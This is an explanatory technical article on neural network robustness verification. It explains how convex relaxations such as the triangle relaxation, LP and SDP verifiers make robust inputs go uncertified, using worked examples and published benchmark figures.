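# Fixed constraint sets in neural network robustness verification and how they underestimate robustness

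## What a robustness verifier computes

Neural network robustness verification aims to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. The field responds to adversarial examples, which a network misclassifies, often with high confidence, even though they differ only slightly from inputs it classifies correctly. Attack programs search for such examples, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake noted in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that defences which looked successful when published have often fallen to a later attack. Unlike an attack program, a verifier aims for a proof that covers every permitted change.

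Most verifiers replace the network with simpler constraints that allow every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If none of the allowed outputs is a misclassification, the network is proven robust on that input. If one is, the calculation does not show whether the network can actually produce it. Robust inputs can therefore fail verification, which makes the network look less robust than it is.

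### The worst-case margin

A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. Take an input x whose right class is t. The perturbation set contains all inputs within a stated distance ε of x, which usually means that no coordinate changes by more than ε:

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to eight brightness steps out of 255, all of them at once and independently. Now pick a wrong class j and write f for the scores. The worst-case margin is the largest lead that j can gain over t:

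l*(j) = maximum over x′ in B(x) of [ f(x′)ⱼ − f(x′)ₜ ]

The input is robust if l* is below zero for every wrong class. A ten-class problem therefore needs nine maximisations per input. An input that the network already misclassifies is not robust, because x belongs to its own perturbation set.

A verifier computes a certified bound L that is provably at or above l*. If L is below zero, so is l*, and the verifier certifies the input once this holds for every wrong class. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) minimises the right score minus the wrong one and checks whether a lower bound is above zero, which is an equivalent test.

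### Why the exact maximum is hard to find

A typical network alternates linear steps with a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The most studied activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so it has two linear pieces. If we knew which piece every neuron was on, the whole network would be linear, and we could find the worst-case margin with a linear program (LP), a standard and fast kind of optimisation.

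Often, a neuron's input stays positive or stays negative throughout the perturbation set. Such a neuron is called stable, and only one linear piece of its activation function applies. An unstable neuron's input can fall on either piece, so n unstable neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations to check.

A toy network with a single input x illustrates the procedure. The right class has the constant score 0.6, and the wrong class has the score max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). With an input of 0 and ε = 1, x ranges from −1 to 1. Both ReLUs are unstable, so there are four combinations of active and inactive states. One is impossible, since 2x − 1 cannot be positive while x is negative. In each of the other three, the margin is linear in x, and its maximum over the three is −0.1, at x = 0.5. So l* = −0.1, and because this is negative, the input is robust.

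In real networks, the number of unstable neurons affects verification time far more than the total number of neurons. Tjeng and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. The first averaged about 121 unstable neurons per input, and their exact verifier took 3.5 seconds. The second averaged about 546 and took 136 seconds.

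Better engineering reduces this computation but is unlikely to eliminate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case would also yield fast methods for a vast family of problems that have none known. Strictly, "NP-complete" applies to searching for an input that violates the property. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, and according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) it remains so for networks only four neurons wide.

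*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not remove the hard cases of exact verification. The proof turns a logical formula, made of clauses with three terms each, into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output equals one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. It is NP-hard to distinguish a fully satisfiable formula from one in which at least a tenth of the clauses must always fail, and the difference in maximum output between the two cases grows with the number of clauses. Random noise of a fixed small size on every weight therefore almost never changes the answer. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The theorem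 concerns worst-case networks, and typical trained networks may well be easier to verify.

### The triangle relaxation

Verifiers usually solve a relaxation instead of the exact problem. A relaxation is an easier problem whose feasible set contains all of the network's true behaviour, plus some behaviour the network cannot produce. The maximum over this larger set is at least as high as the true maximum, so the answer is a valid L.

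The basic building block goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, z), and z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive (this l is unrelated to l*). The graph of the ReLU over that interval is a bent line. Ehlers replaces it by three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

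Together they describe a filled triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower edges are the graph of the ReLU, and the third edge joins the ends of that graph. No smaller convex set contains the graph, so this is the best convex relaxation of one ReLU if the interval is the only information about z. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for an interval from −1 to 1.

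The triangle can also be derived from an exact description of the ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU with a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the possible pairs (z, y) are exactly the points of the triangle. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a tighter encoding is possible if one also uses the fact that z is a weighted sum of earlier neurons with their own bounds.

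In the toy network, the first ReLU outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, but its triangle relaxation allows 0.75, while the second ReLU can still output 0. The relaxed margin at this point is 0.75 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.15, which is the maximum, so L = 0.15. Since l* = −0.1, the input is robust, but the verifier fails to certify it.

### LP, semidefinite, bound-propagation and complete verifiers

An LP verifier writes the three inequalities for every unstable neuron, adds the linear equations for the rest of the network, and uses a solver to minimize the margin. It first needs an interval for each neuron. Interval arithmetic gives a rough one by adding up the smallest and largest possible contributions from the previous layer. Ehlers tightens these intervals by solving two more linear programs per neuron, one for each endpoint. Salman and colleagues observe that this can mean solving millions of sub-problems in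 large networks.

A semidefinite verifier solves a semidefinite program (SDP), which encodes ReLUs using products of neuron values. These products are collected in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. The resulting bounds are typically tighter than an LP verifier's, but computing them takes much more time and memory.

Bound-propagation verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep only one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per neuron. Starting from the margin, they substitute these bounds layer by layer until only the input is left, then compute the worst case over the perturbation set with simple arithmetic. In the toy network, the upper edge of the first triangle and the lower bound y ≥ 0 for the second ReLU give L = 0.4, worse than the LP's 0.15. But any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, and α = 1/4 recovers 0.15. These verifiers are attractive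 because they are fast. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines bound propagation with semidefinite ideas and includes tests on networks of 65,000 neurons, where traditional LP and SDP methods are computationally infeasible.

Some complete verifiers pass the exact encoding, with its 0-or-1 switches, to an integer-programming solver. Others use branch and bound. They split the query into cases, for instance by fixing an unstable neuron to one piece and then to the other, bound each case with a relaxation that is fast to compute, and split again any case whose bound is inconclusive. At the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools ran bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

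### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with either a proof of robustness or an actual adversarial example. The relaxations above are sound because L never falls below l*, and they are incomplete because L can be positive while l* is negative. A valid bound rules out false positives, so the only possible errors are false negatives, which are robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify.

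That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of rounded operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

A few papers use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) calls verification by convex relaxation "complete, but unsound" because the relaxation includes every output the network can reach (hence complete) along with some it cannot (hence unsound). When the question is robustness, those unreachable outputs can make the verifier reject robust inputs, and Papamichail and colleagues say that the exact encoding would confirm every region the relaxation certifies. The meaning of "false negative" can also be reversed. *Adversarial Robustness of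 Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, treats a violation as the thing to detect, so under its convention a robust input that the verifier rejects is a false positive, or false alarm.

### Verified accuracy and true robust accuracy

Researchers usually summarise a verifier's results over a test set as verified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust. True robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that are in fact robust. A sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, so verified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, and the difference consists entirely of false negatives.

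An attack limits the same quantity from above. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point in the perturbation set, repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the wrong class's lead, and moves back into the set whenever a step leaves it. Each success exhibits an adversarial example and so proves that one input is not robust. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, put the two facts together:

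verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ 1 − share of inputs on which the attack succeeds

In this inequality the attack's share includes inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

For a few networks the middle term is known exactly. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for several classifiers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and set their results beside PGD and the best certified figures published before. Restated as accuracies, three of their cases read:

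| Network | ε | Earlier verified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, trained on an LP-based bound | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% |
| Small convolutional network, trained on an LP-based bound | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

In the second row, almost all of the uncertainty came from the verifier, because the exact value was less than one point below the PGD upper bound and almost six points above the certified figure. In the third row, the uncertainty was split more evenly between the verifier and PGD. About 23% of the test images were neither certified nor broken by PGD. The exact verifier found somewhat more than half of these to be robust, and the rest had adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Nobody could have told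 the two groups apart without the exact results, so it is a mistake to read "not certified" as "not robust" when it means "undecided".

A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with current methods and ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier, a wide convolutional network for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, had a standard accuracy of 85.37%. At ε = 2/255, its certified accuracy was 60.28%, and 14.33% of the queries timed out. If all the other queries ended in a verdict, its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

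## How a fixed constraint set turns robust inputs into undecided ones

Most relaxation-based verifiers use a fixed constraint set. Their designers choose in advance which kinds of inequality represent a neuron, such as the three sides of the triangle, and the verifier uses the same kinds for every input. The numbers in the inequalities, such as l and u, change with the input. If the bound L is above zero, the verifier stops without a verdict, even when one more inequality would have completed the proof.

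### A worked example: the larger of two numbers

Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

When x₁ is larger than x₂, the ReLU adds the difference and f equals x₁. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and f equals x₂. So f is the larger of its two inputs. In the perturbation set of the point (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.5, both inputs range from 0 to 1. The largest value of f on this set is 1.

Write r for the ReLU's output. The ReLU's input, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1 and 1, so the upper edge of its triangle is r ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ to both sides gives

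f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 1.5. The real ReLU outputs 0 there, but the triangle allows r = 0.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses the same value of 1.5 in a proof about the limits of the triangle.

Suppose that f is the score of a wrong class and that the right class always scores 1.2. The input is robust because f never exceeds 1, so l* = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The triangle relaxation gives L = 0.3, which doesn't prove robustness because it isn't negative. The verifier can still check for a counterexample by running the real network at (1, 1), where the relaxed maximum occurs. The network returns 1, which is below 1.2, so that point is not a counterexample. When the relaxed maximum is not negative but the true value at the same point is negative, *Fit-LRP* (2026) classes the result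 as inconclusive until the verifier has a tighter bound.

One more inequality, r ≤ 1 − x₂, is enough here. It holds for the real network. If the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, the output is at most 1 − x₂ because x₁ ≤ 1. If it outputs 0, the inequality holds because x₂ ≤ 1. Adding x₂ to both sides gives f ≤ 1, the exact maximum, so L drops to −0.2 and the verifier certifies the input. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the same case to show what a stronger relaxation gains over the triangle relaxation.

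The triangle lacks this inequality because it depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference. That difference is 0 everywhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so the triangle allows r = 0.5 at every point there. Every convex relaxation must allow r = 0.5 at the center, (0.5, 0.5), because the center is halfway between (1, 0), where r is 1, and (0, 1), where r is 0, and a convex set that contains two points also contains their midpoint. This does no harm, since f is then only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But the corner (1, 1) does not lie between any other points of the square, so a convex relaxation does not have to allow r = 0.5 there.

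Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) derived the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU that accounts for each input's range in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. For this ReLU, their upper inequalities are r ≤ x₁ and r ≤ 1 − x₂. Averaging the two gives the triangle's upper edge, which implies neither of them.

With more inputs, the difference can be much larger. For example, a ReLU might add half of its n inputs and subtract the other half, with every input between 0 and 1. When all the inputs are 1, they cancel and the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to n/4, which is 25 for a neuron with 100 inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

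### A smaller feasible set never gives a worse bound

The drop from 1.5 to 1 is an instance of a general fact. If A and B are relaxations of the same query and the feasible set of B lies inside that of A, then L_A ≥ L_B.

Some point in B attains the maximum over B, L_B. This point also belongs to A, so the maximum over A is at least L_B.

B therefore certifies every input that A certifies, because if L_A is below zero for every wrong class, so is L_B. Any robust input that B fails to certify is also one that A fails to certify, so B has no more false negatives than A. However, B may do no better than A. Adding r ≤ x₁ to the triangle in the example shrinks the feasible set but leaves the bound at 1.5, because at (1, 1) the new inequality only requires r ≤ 1.

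Maleki and Adibi state this fact as a proposition and also demonstrate it on a trained network, using an input whose correct class is 8. They removed a semidefinite verifier's constraints that a ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least as large as its input. The weakened verifier computed negative bounds for eight of the nine wrong classes but a bound of 0.0355 for class 2, so it did not certify the input. When they restored the two constraints, all nine bounds fell and the one for class 2 became −0.1793, which was enough to certify the input. The weakened verifier's result was therefore a false negative, caused by the loose bound for class 2 alone.

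The comparison requires one feasible set to contain the other, and for many pairs of relaxations neither does. For example, Salman and colleagues point out that the LP relaxation is sometimes tighter than the semidefinite one, as when a layer has only one neuron, and sometimes looser.

### Joining constraints or keeping the better bound

When neither relaxation contains the other, a verifier can impose both constraint sets at once. The new feasible set is the overlap of the two original feasible sets, so the joint bound is at least as good as either separate bound.

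It can be strictly better. For the same square and the same ReLU, |x₁ − x₂| equals 2r − x₁ + x₂, and its true maximum is 1.

- If r ≤ x₁ is the only upper limit on r, the expression is at most x₁ + x₂, which reaches 2 at (1, 1).
- If r ≤ 1 − x₂ is the only upper limit, the expression is at most 2 − x₁ − x₂, which reaches 2 at (0, 0).
- With both limits, adding them gives 2r ≤ 1 + x₁ − x₂, so the expression is at most 1.

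Keeping the better of the two separate bounds would give 2. Applying both constraints together gives the exact answer, because each inequality excludes the point that made the other's bound too loose.

A joint problem is larger and needs a solver that can handle both kinds of constraint, so running two verifiers separately often takes less computation. It then helps to compare their bounds class by class. One verifier might get a negative bound for every wrong class except class 2, and the other for every wrong class except class 5. Neither verifier certifies the input alone, but their bounds together prove that it is robust.

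Some verifiers combine constraints within each layer. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how SDP-CROWN confines the inputs of a layer's ReLUs to the overlap of a box and an ellipsoid.

### An added constraint must hold for the real network

A constraint that excludes values the network can produce may push L below l*, and the verifier may then certify an input that is not robust. Suppose a programmer types r ≤ 0.9 − x₂ instead of r ≤ 1 − x₂. The bound on f becomes 0.9, so the verifier wrongly certifies that f is always below 0.95, even though f equals 1 at (1, 0).

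Even the triangle's inequalities are invalid if a verifier applies them to the wrong neuron, as Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*. If a stable neuron's input z ranges from −3 to −1, its output y is always 0, but the formula for the upper edge gives y ≤ −(z + 3)/2. Together with y ≥ 0, this leaves only z = −3 and discards nearly all of the perturbation set. Anderson and colleagues therefore require l ≤ 0 ≤ u before they use the formula.

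### Where the slack comes from

The slack of a relaxation is the difference between L and l*. One cause is that the triangle treats each neuron separately. Add a second ReLU to the example, with output s = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and let the network compute x₂ + r − s. At most one of the two ReLUs is active at a time, so r − s always equals x₁ − x₂, and the network's output is x₁, which is at most 1. Two separate triangles allow r = 0.5 and s = 0 at (1, 1), which gives 1.5 again. Adding the constraint r − s = x₁ − x₂, which involves both neurons, lowers the bound to 1. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses multi-neuron constraints to capture such interactions between neurons.

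Whether a constraint helps depends on which neurons it relates. Mao and colleagues note that a method that groups only unstable neurons does no better than the triangle relaxation in the original example, because the example has only one unstable neuron. The missing constraint is one that relates r to x₂, which reaches the output through a stable neuron.

Slack also arises because verifiers keep a separate interval for each neuron. Together, these intervals describe a box, and the values that the neurons can take at the same time usually fill only part of it. In the example, let z = x₁ − x₂. The intervals allow any z from −1 to 1 with any x₂ from 0 to 1, which gives a box of area 2. But z must lie between −x₂ and 1 − x₂, so the possible pairs fill only a parallelogram of area 1. The corner of the box with z = 1 and x₂ = 1 is impossible because it would need x₁ = 2, and x₁ is at most 1.

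A relaxation built over the box must still allow r = 1 at that corner. It must also allow r = 0 at the corner with z = −1 and x₂ = 1, so by convexity it must allow r = 0.5 halfway between them, at the troublesome point (1, 1). Mao and colleagues derive the inequality r ≤ 1 − x₂ by using the parallelogram, where z cannot exceed 0 when x₂ = 1. An LP verifier keeps the equation z = x₁ − x₂, but it builds its triangle from the interval of z alone.

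In high dimensions, a box can be much larger than the set it encloses. If the true set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or 28 times for n = 784. Chiu and colleagues call this slack geometric loss. They distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from the choice of linear bounds over the enlarged set.

The intervals can also be too wide. The upper edge of a triangle joins the points on the ReLU graph at l and u. Because the graph is convex, moving these points outwards never lowers the edge over the original interval, so the triangle for the original interval lies inside the triangle for the wider one. Anderson and colleagues prove this for one-layer networks. By the general fact above, wider intervals can never improve L. If a verifier used the interval from −2 to 2 for x₁ − x₂, when the real range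 is −1 to 1, the bound on f would rise from 1.5 to 2.

A wide interval in one layer causes trouble in the next. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, f − 1.2). Since f never exceeds 1, this neuron always outputs 0. Whether a verifier can tell depends on its bound for f:

| How the verifier bounds f | Upper bound on f | Interval for f − 1.2 | Largest error of the later neuron's triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
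| Interval arithmetic | 2 | −1.2 to 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Triangle | 1.5 | −1.2 to 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Triangle plus r ≤ 1 − x₂ | 1 | −1.2 to −0.2 | None, because the neuron is stable |

In the first two rows, a neuron that never becomes active counts as unstable and adds slack of its own.

The quality of the final bound depends crucially on the bounds for intermediate neurons (*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, 2018). But tightening every interval with linear programs, as Ehlers does, is slow in large networks. Verifiers therefore usually compute the intermediate bounds with fast propagation methods and use the slower relaxation only for the output (*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, 2021). Tightening the intermediate bounds also has quickly diminishing returns (*Fit-LRP*).

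Good intervals [l, u] can matter more than a tighter relaxation of each neuron. The tightest relaxation of a ReLU over the ranges of its inputs uses information from the preceding layer only, whereas l and u may come from a calculation over the whole network. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) gives a very small network on which a version of this relaxation without separate l and u is looser than the triangle relaxation, which takes less computation. A verifier that keeps both sets of constraints avoids the problem, which is another reason to combine constraints.

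### Why slack grows with ε and with depth

A triangle's error is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), because the upper edge moves away from the ReLU's graph up to that point and back towards it afterwards. This maximum depends on where 0 lies in the interval as well as on the width, so a neuron that is almost stable adds little error. For example, the maximum is 0.5 for the interval from −1 to 1, but only 0.19/2 = 0.095 for the equally wide interval from −0.1 to 1.9.

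For a network with one hidden layer, these errors bound the slack, L − l*. At the input where the relaxation reaches its maximum L, the real network's margin is at most l*. That margin differs from L only because the relaxation's ReLU outputs can be too high, each by at most −lu/(u − l). The triangle never allows an output that is too low, so an error raises the margin only if the output's weight in the margin is positive. L − l* is therefore at most the sum, over unstable neurons with positive weights, of the weight times −lu/(u − l). Anderson and colleagues prove a bound of this form. In the example, the one unstable neuron has weight 1 and a largest error of 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the slack, 1.5 − 1.

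A larger ε widens every interval. Consider a first-layer neuron that receives z₀ at the unperturbed input, and let w be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Its interval runs from z₀ − εw to z₀ + εw. The neuron is stable as long as εw is less than |z₀|, and beyond that its largest error is

(ε²w² − z₀²) / (2εw)

With z₀ = 1 and w = 10, the error is 0 at ε = 0.1, 0.75 at ε = 0.2 and 1.875 at ε = 0.4. So raising ε makes more neurons unstable and increases the error of neurons that were already unstable.

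In the running example, with the centre fixed at (0.5, 0.5), the true maximum of f is 0.5 + ε, while the triangle gives 0.5 + 2ε. The input is robust for every ε below 0.7, but the triangle certifies it only for ε below 0.35. From 0.35 up to 0.7, the input is therefore a false negative. From 0.7 on, it is no longer robust, so failing to certify it is correct.

In larger networks the slack does not necessarily rise at every step, because l* also rises with ε. But as l* approaches zero, less slack is enough to push L past zero. Maleki and Adibi make this point in explaining why loose relaxations produce more false negatives at larger ε.

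Depth adds to the slack because each layer's intervals inherit the errors of the layers before. The example extends naturally: to find the largest of three numbers, compare the larger of the first two with the third, and so on, adding one ReLU layer per input. If U is the triangle bound on the largest number so far, the next ReLU receives a value between −1 and U, and the new bound works out as U + 1/(U + 1). With every input between 0 and 1, the results are:

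| Number of inputs | ReLU layers | True maximum | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.55 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 4.00 |

The bound grows without limit, although the true maximum never changes. Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation that also uses the ranges of each ReLU's inputs stays exact on this network for any number of inputs.

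Radius and depth also act together in trained networks. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports an experiment with eight layers that used zonotope propagation, which bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines. As the perturbation radius increased a hundredfold, the ratio of the computed enclosure's size to the radius grew twelvefold.

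## How large the underestimate is in tested networks

In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how much accuracy the triangle relaxation misses when a verifier solves it as well as possible. They tightened every neuron's interval with linear programs, as Ehlers does, then solved one more program per wrong class. They proved that no verifier that relaxes each neuron separately can do better. They estimate that running this method on ten images with a network of 10,000 neurons takes about 100,000 programs, or 11 days at ten seconds per program. Their experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

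Salman and colleagues compared this best LP with a fast approximation, PGD attacks and the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, with a one-hour time limit for the solver. Wong and Kolter's fast approximation replaces the LP solver with bound propagation. Salman and colleagues report robust error, so the accuracies below are 100% minus their figures. All the networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

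| Training | ε | Verified by fast approximation | Verified by best LP | Verified by mixed-integer solver | Upper limit from adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.84% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96% | 46.63% |
| PGD attacks | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.82% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| LP-based bound | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |
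| LP-based bound | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 40.15% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, the best LP certified 38.41% of the test images, about ten points more than the fast approximation. The mixed-integer solver certified 65.63%, so the LP underestimated robust accuracy by at least 27 points. The gap may be as large as 45 points, because the solver ran out of time on another 18% of the images. The LP therefore failed to certify between 41% and 54% of the robust images.

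The underestimate was much smaller for the network trained on the LP-based bound. At the same ε, the LP certified 82.76% of images and the exact figure is 85.55%, so the LP missed only about 3% of the robust images. At ε = 0.3, the LP understated robust accuracy by just 0.32 points, while the PGD attack overstated it by 2.56 points. But that network classified only 61% of unperturbed images correctly.

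### The gap in certified radius

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε at which each verifier could certify an image (the certified radius) and compared it with the smallest ε at which they found an adversarial example with PGD (the PGD radius). On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the LP-based bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. Networks with random weights had ratios of 2 to 3.

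These ratios are upper limits on the underestimate, because PGD can miss adversarial examples at smaller radii. They also come from only ten images per dataset, since each search repeats the whole LP computation at several values of ε. Solving the LP exactly was still of limited use on these images, because its certified radius was only slightly larger than the fast approximation's.

### Growth with depth and radius

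Papamichail and colleagues studied how the relaxation's error depends on a network's depth and on ε. They replaced every ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle, which turns the network into one linear function. They then measured the distance between this function's output and the real network's output at the same input. The triangle relaxation always allows the linear function's output, so this distance is a lower bound on the relaxation's largest error. The distance differs from the slack L − l*, which compares two maxima over the perturbation set.

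The depth experiment used 30 random networks, one for each depth from 1 to 30 hidden layers. Each layer had between 2 and 100 neurons, with weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.025, the average distance grew exponentially with depth.

Much of this growth comes from scale. Random weights of this size can make the scores themselves grow from layer to layer, and multiplying every score and error by ten would not change which inputs a verifier certifies. Papamichail and colleagues therefore also divided the distance by the largest output that interval arithmetic allows. This ratio still rose with depth, but only linearly.

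The averages are based on 100,000 sample inputs that, according to the paper, came from the whole cube from −1 to 1, but the intervals were for a box that extends only 0.025 from the origin. Most samples would then lie outside the set on which the relaxation is valid. The paper's analytical lower bound on the error, which also grew exponentially, avoids this problem because it uses only the origin.

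The radius experiment used two small trained networks. The MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, and the network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, had hidden layers of 64 and 32. The experiment covered one image per class and values of ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 random inputs drawn from each perturbation set. The average distance grew linearly with ε. The share of inputs that the linear function and the real network classified differently rose rapidly once ε passed a threshold, which varied by class, and approached 100% from ε = 0.5.

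A single input on which the network and the linear function disagree is enough to prevent certification. If the network misclassifies that input, the original image is not robust. If only the linear function is wrong, the relaxation allows a misclassification, so L is not below zero. Verification with these intervals therefore fails well before the disagreement rate approaches 100%.

However, the results at large radii provide little information about false negatives. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. At ε = 0.5 it belongs to every perturbation set, so images from at most one class can be robust, regardless of the verifier used.

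The error also depends on more than depth and radius. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analysed the parallel-line bounds that zonotope propagation uses. For one layer and random inputs, Tang derived a lower bound on the average error that grows with ε, the size of a neuron's weights, and how evenly those weights are spread over the inputs.

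The effect of spreading follows from the interval formula for a first-layer neuron. A neuron with one weight of 1 and a neuron with 100 weights of 0.1 have the same Euclidean norm, but their absolute weights sum to 1 and 10 respectively. If both receive the value 1 at the unperturbed input and ε = 0.2, the first neuron is stable, while the second has the largest error of 0.75 calculated earlier. Depending on the weights learned in training, a verifier can therefore underestimate robustness by very different amounts for two networks of the same depth and width.

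### Networks trained to suit a verifier

Certified training uses this dependence. At each step, the training program computes a bound on the network's worst-case loss over the perturbation set and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. This can make the network more robust, but it can also make the bound tighter, for example by leaving fewer neurons unstable. Training on PGD attacks does not optimize for a tighter bound, because the attacks evaluate the network itself rather than a relaxation of it.

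*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated the share of unstable neurons by running networks on randomly perturbed inputs. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses bounds from interval arithmetic, had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a strong attack-based method.

A network that suits one relaxation may not suit another, even one that is usually tighter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained four-layer MNIST networks with IBP and then verified them in three ways. Restated as verified accuracy, their results are:

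| ε | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% |
| 0.2 | 92.63% | 75.83% | 54.63% |
| 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% |
| 0.4 | 83.24% | 0.43% | 0.02% |

True robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is therefore at least 89.32%, which is at least 87 percentage points more than the fast approximation verified. Anyone using only that approximation would have concluded that the network had almost no provable robustness.

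Interval arithmetic, the crudest of the three, could do best because the feasible sets of these relaxations do not contain one another. Take a neuron whose input z lies between −9 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds its output between 0 and 1, which is the true range. The parallel-line form of the fast approximation has the lower bound y ≥ 0.1z, which allows outputs down to −0.9. If the neuron has a negative weight in the margin, this impossible negative output raises L. CROWN reduces the problem by choosing the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron, but it cannot remove it, because one line cannot follow both lower edges of the triangle. An LP verifier keeps both edges, so its bound is never worse than interval arithmetic's.

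Tighter relaxations are not necessarily better for training either. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write that training on tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than IBP, and cite earlier work that attributes this to a discontinuous training objective. The *CTBENCH* results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. CROWN-IBP, a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines interval arithmetic with CROWN, had higher verified accuracy than IBP at ε = 2/255 (57.11% compared with 55.99%) but lower at ε = 8/255 (32.59% compared with 35.28%).

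A loose verifier can thus be useful in training even when it estimates the robustness of other networks poorly. Salman and colleagues made the same point about their LP results, writing that it may still be possible to train networks on which relaxations are accurate, even if there is a limit on how tight those relaxations can be.

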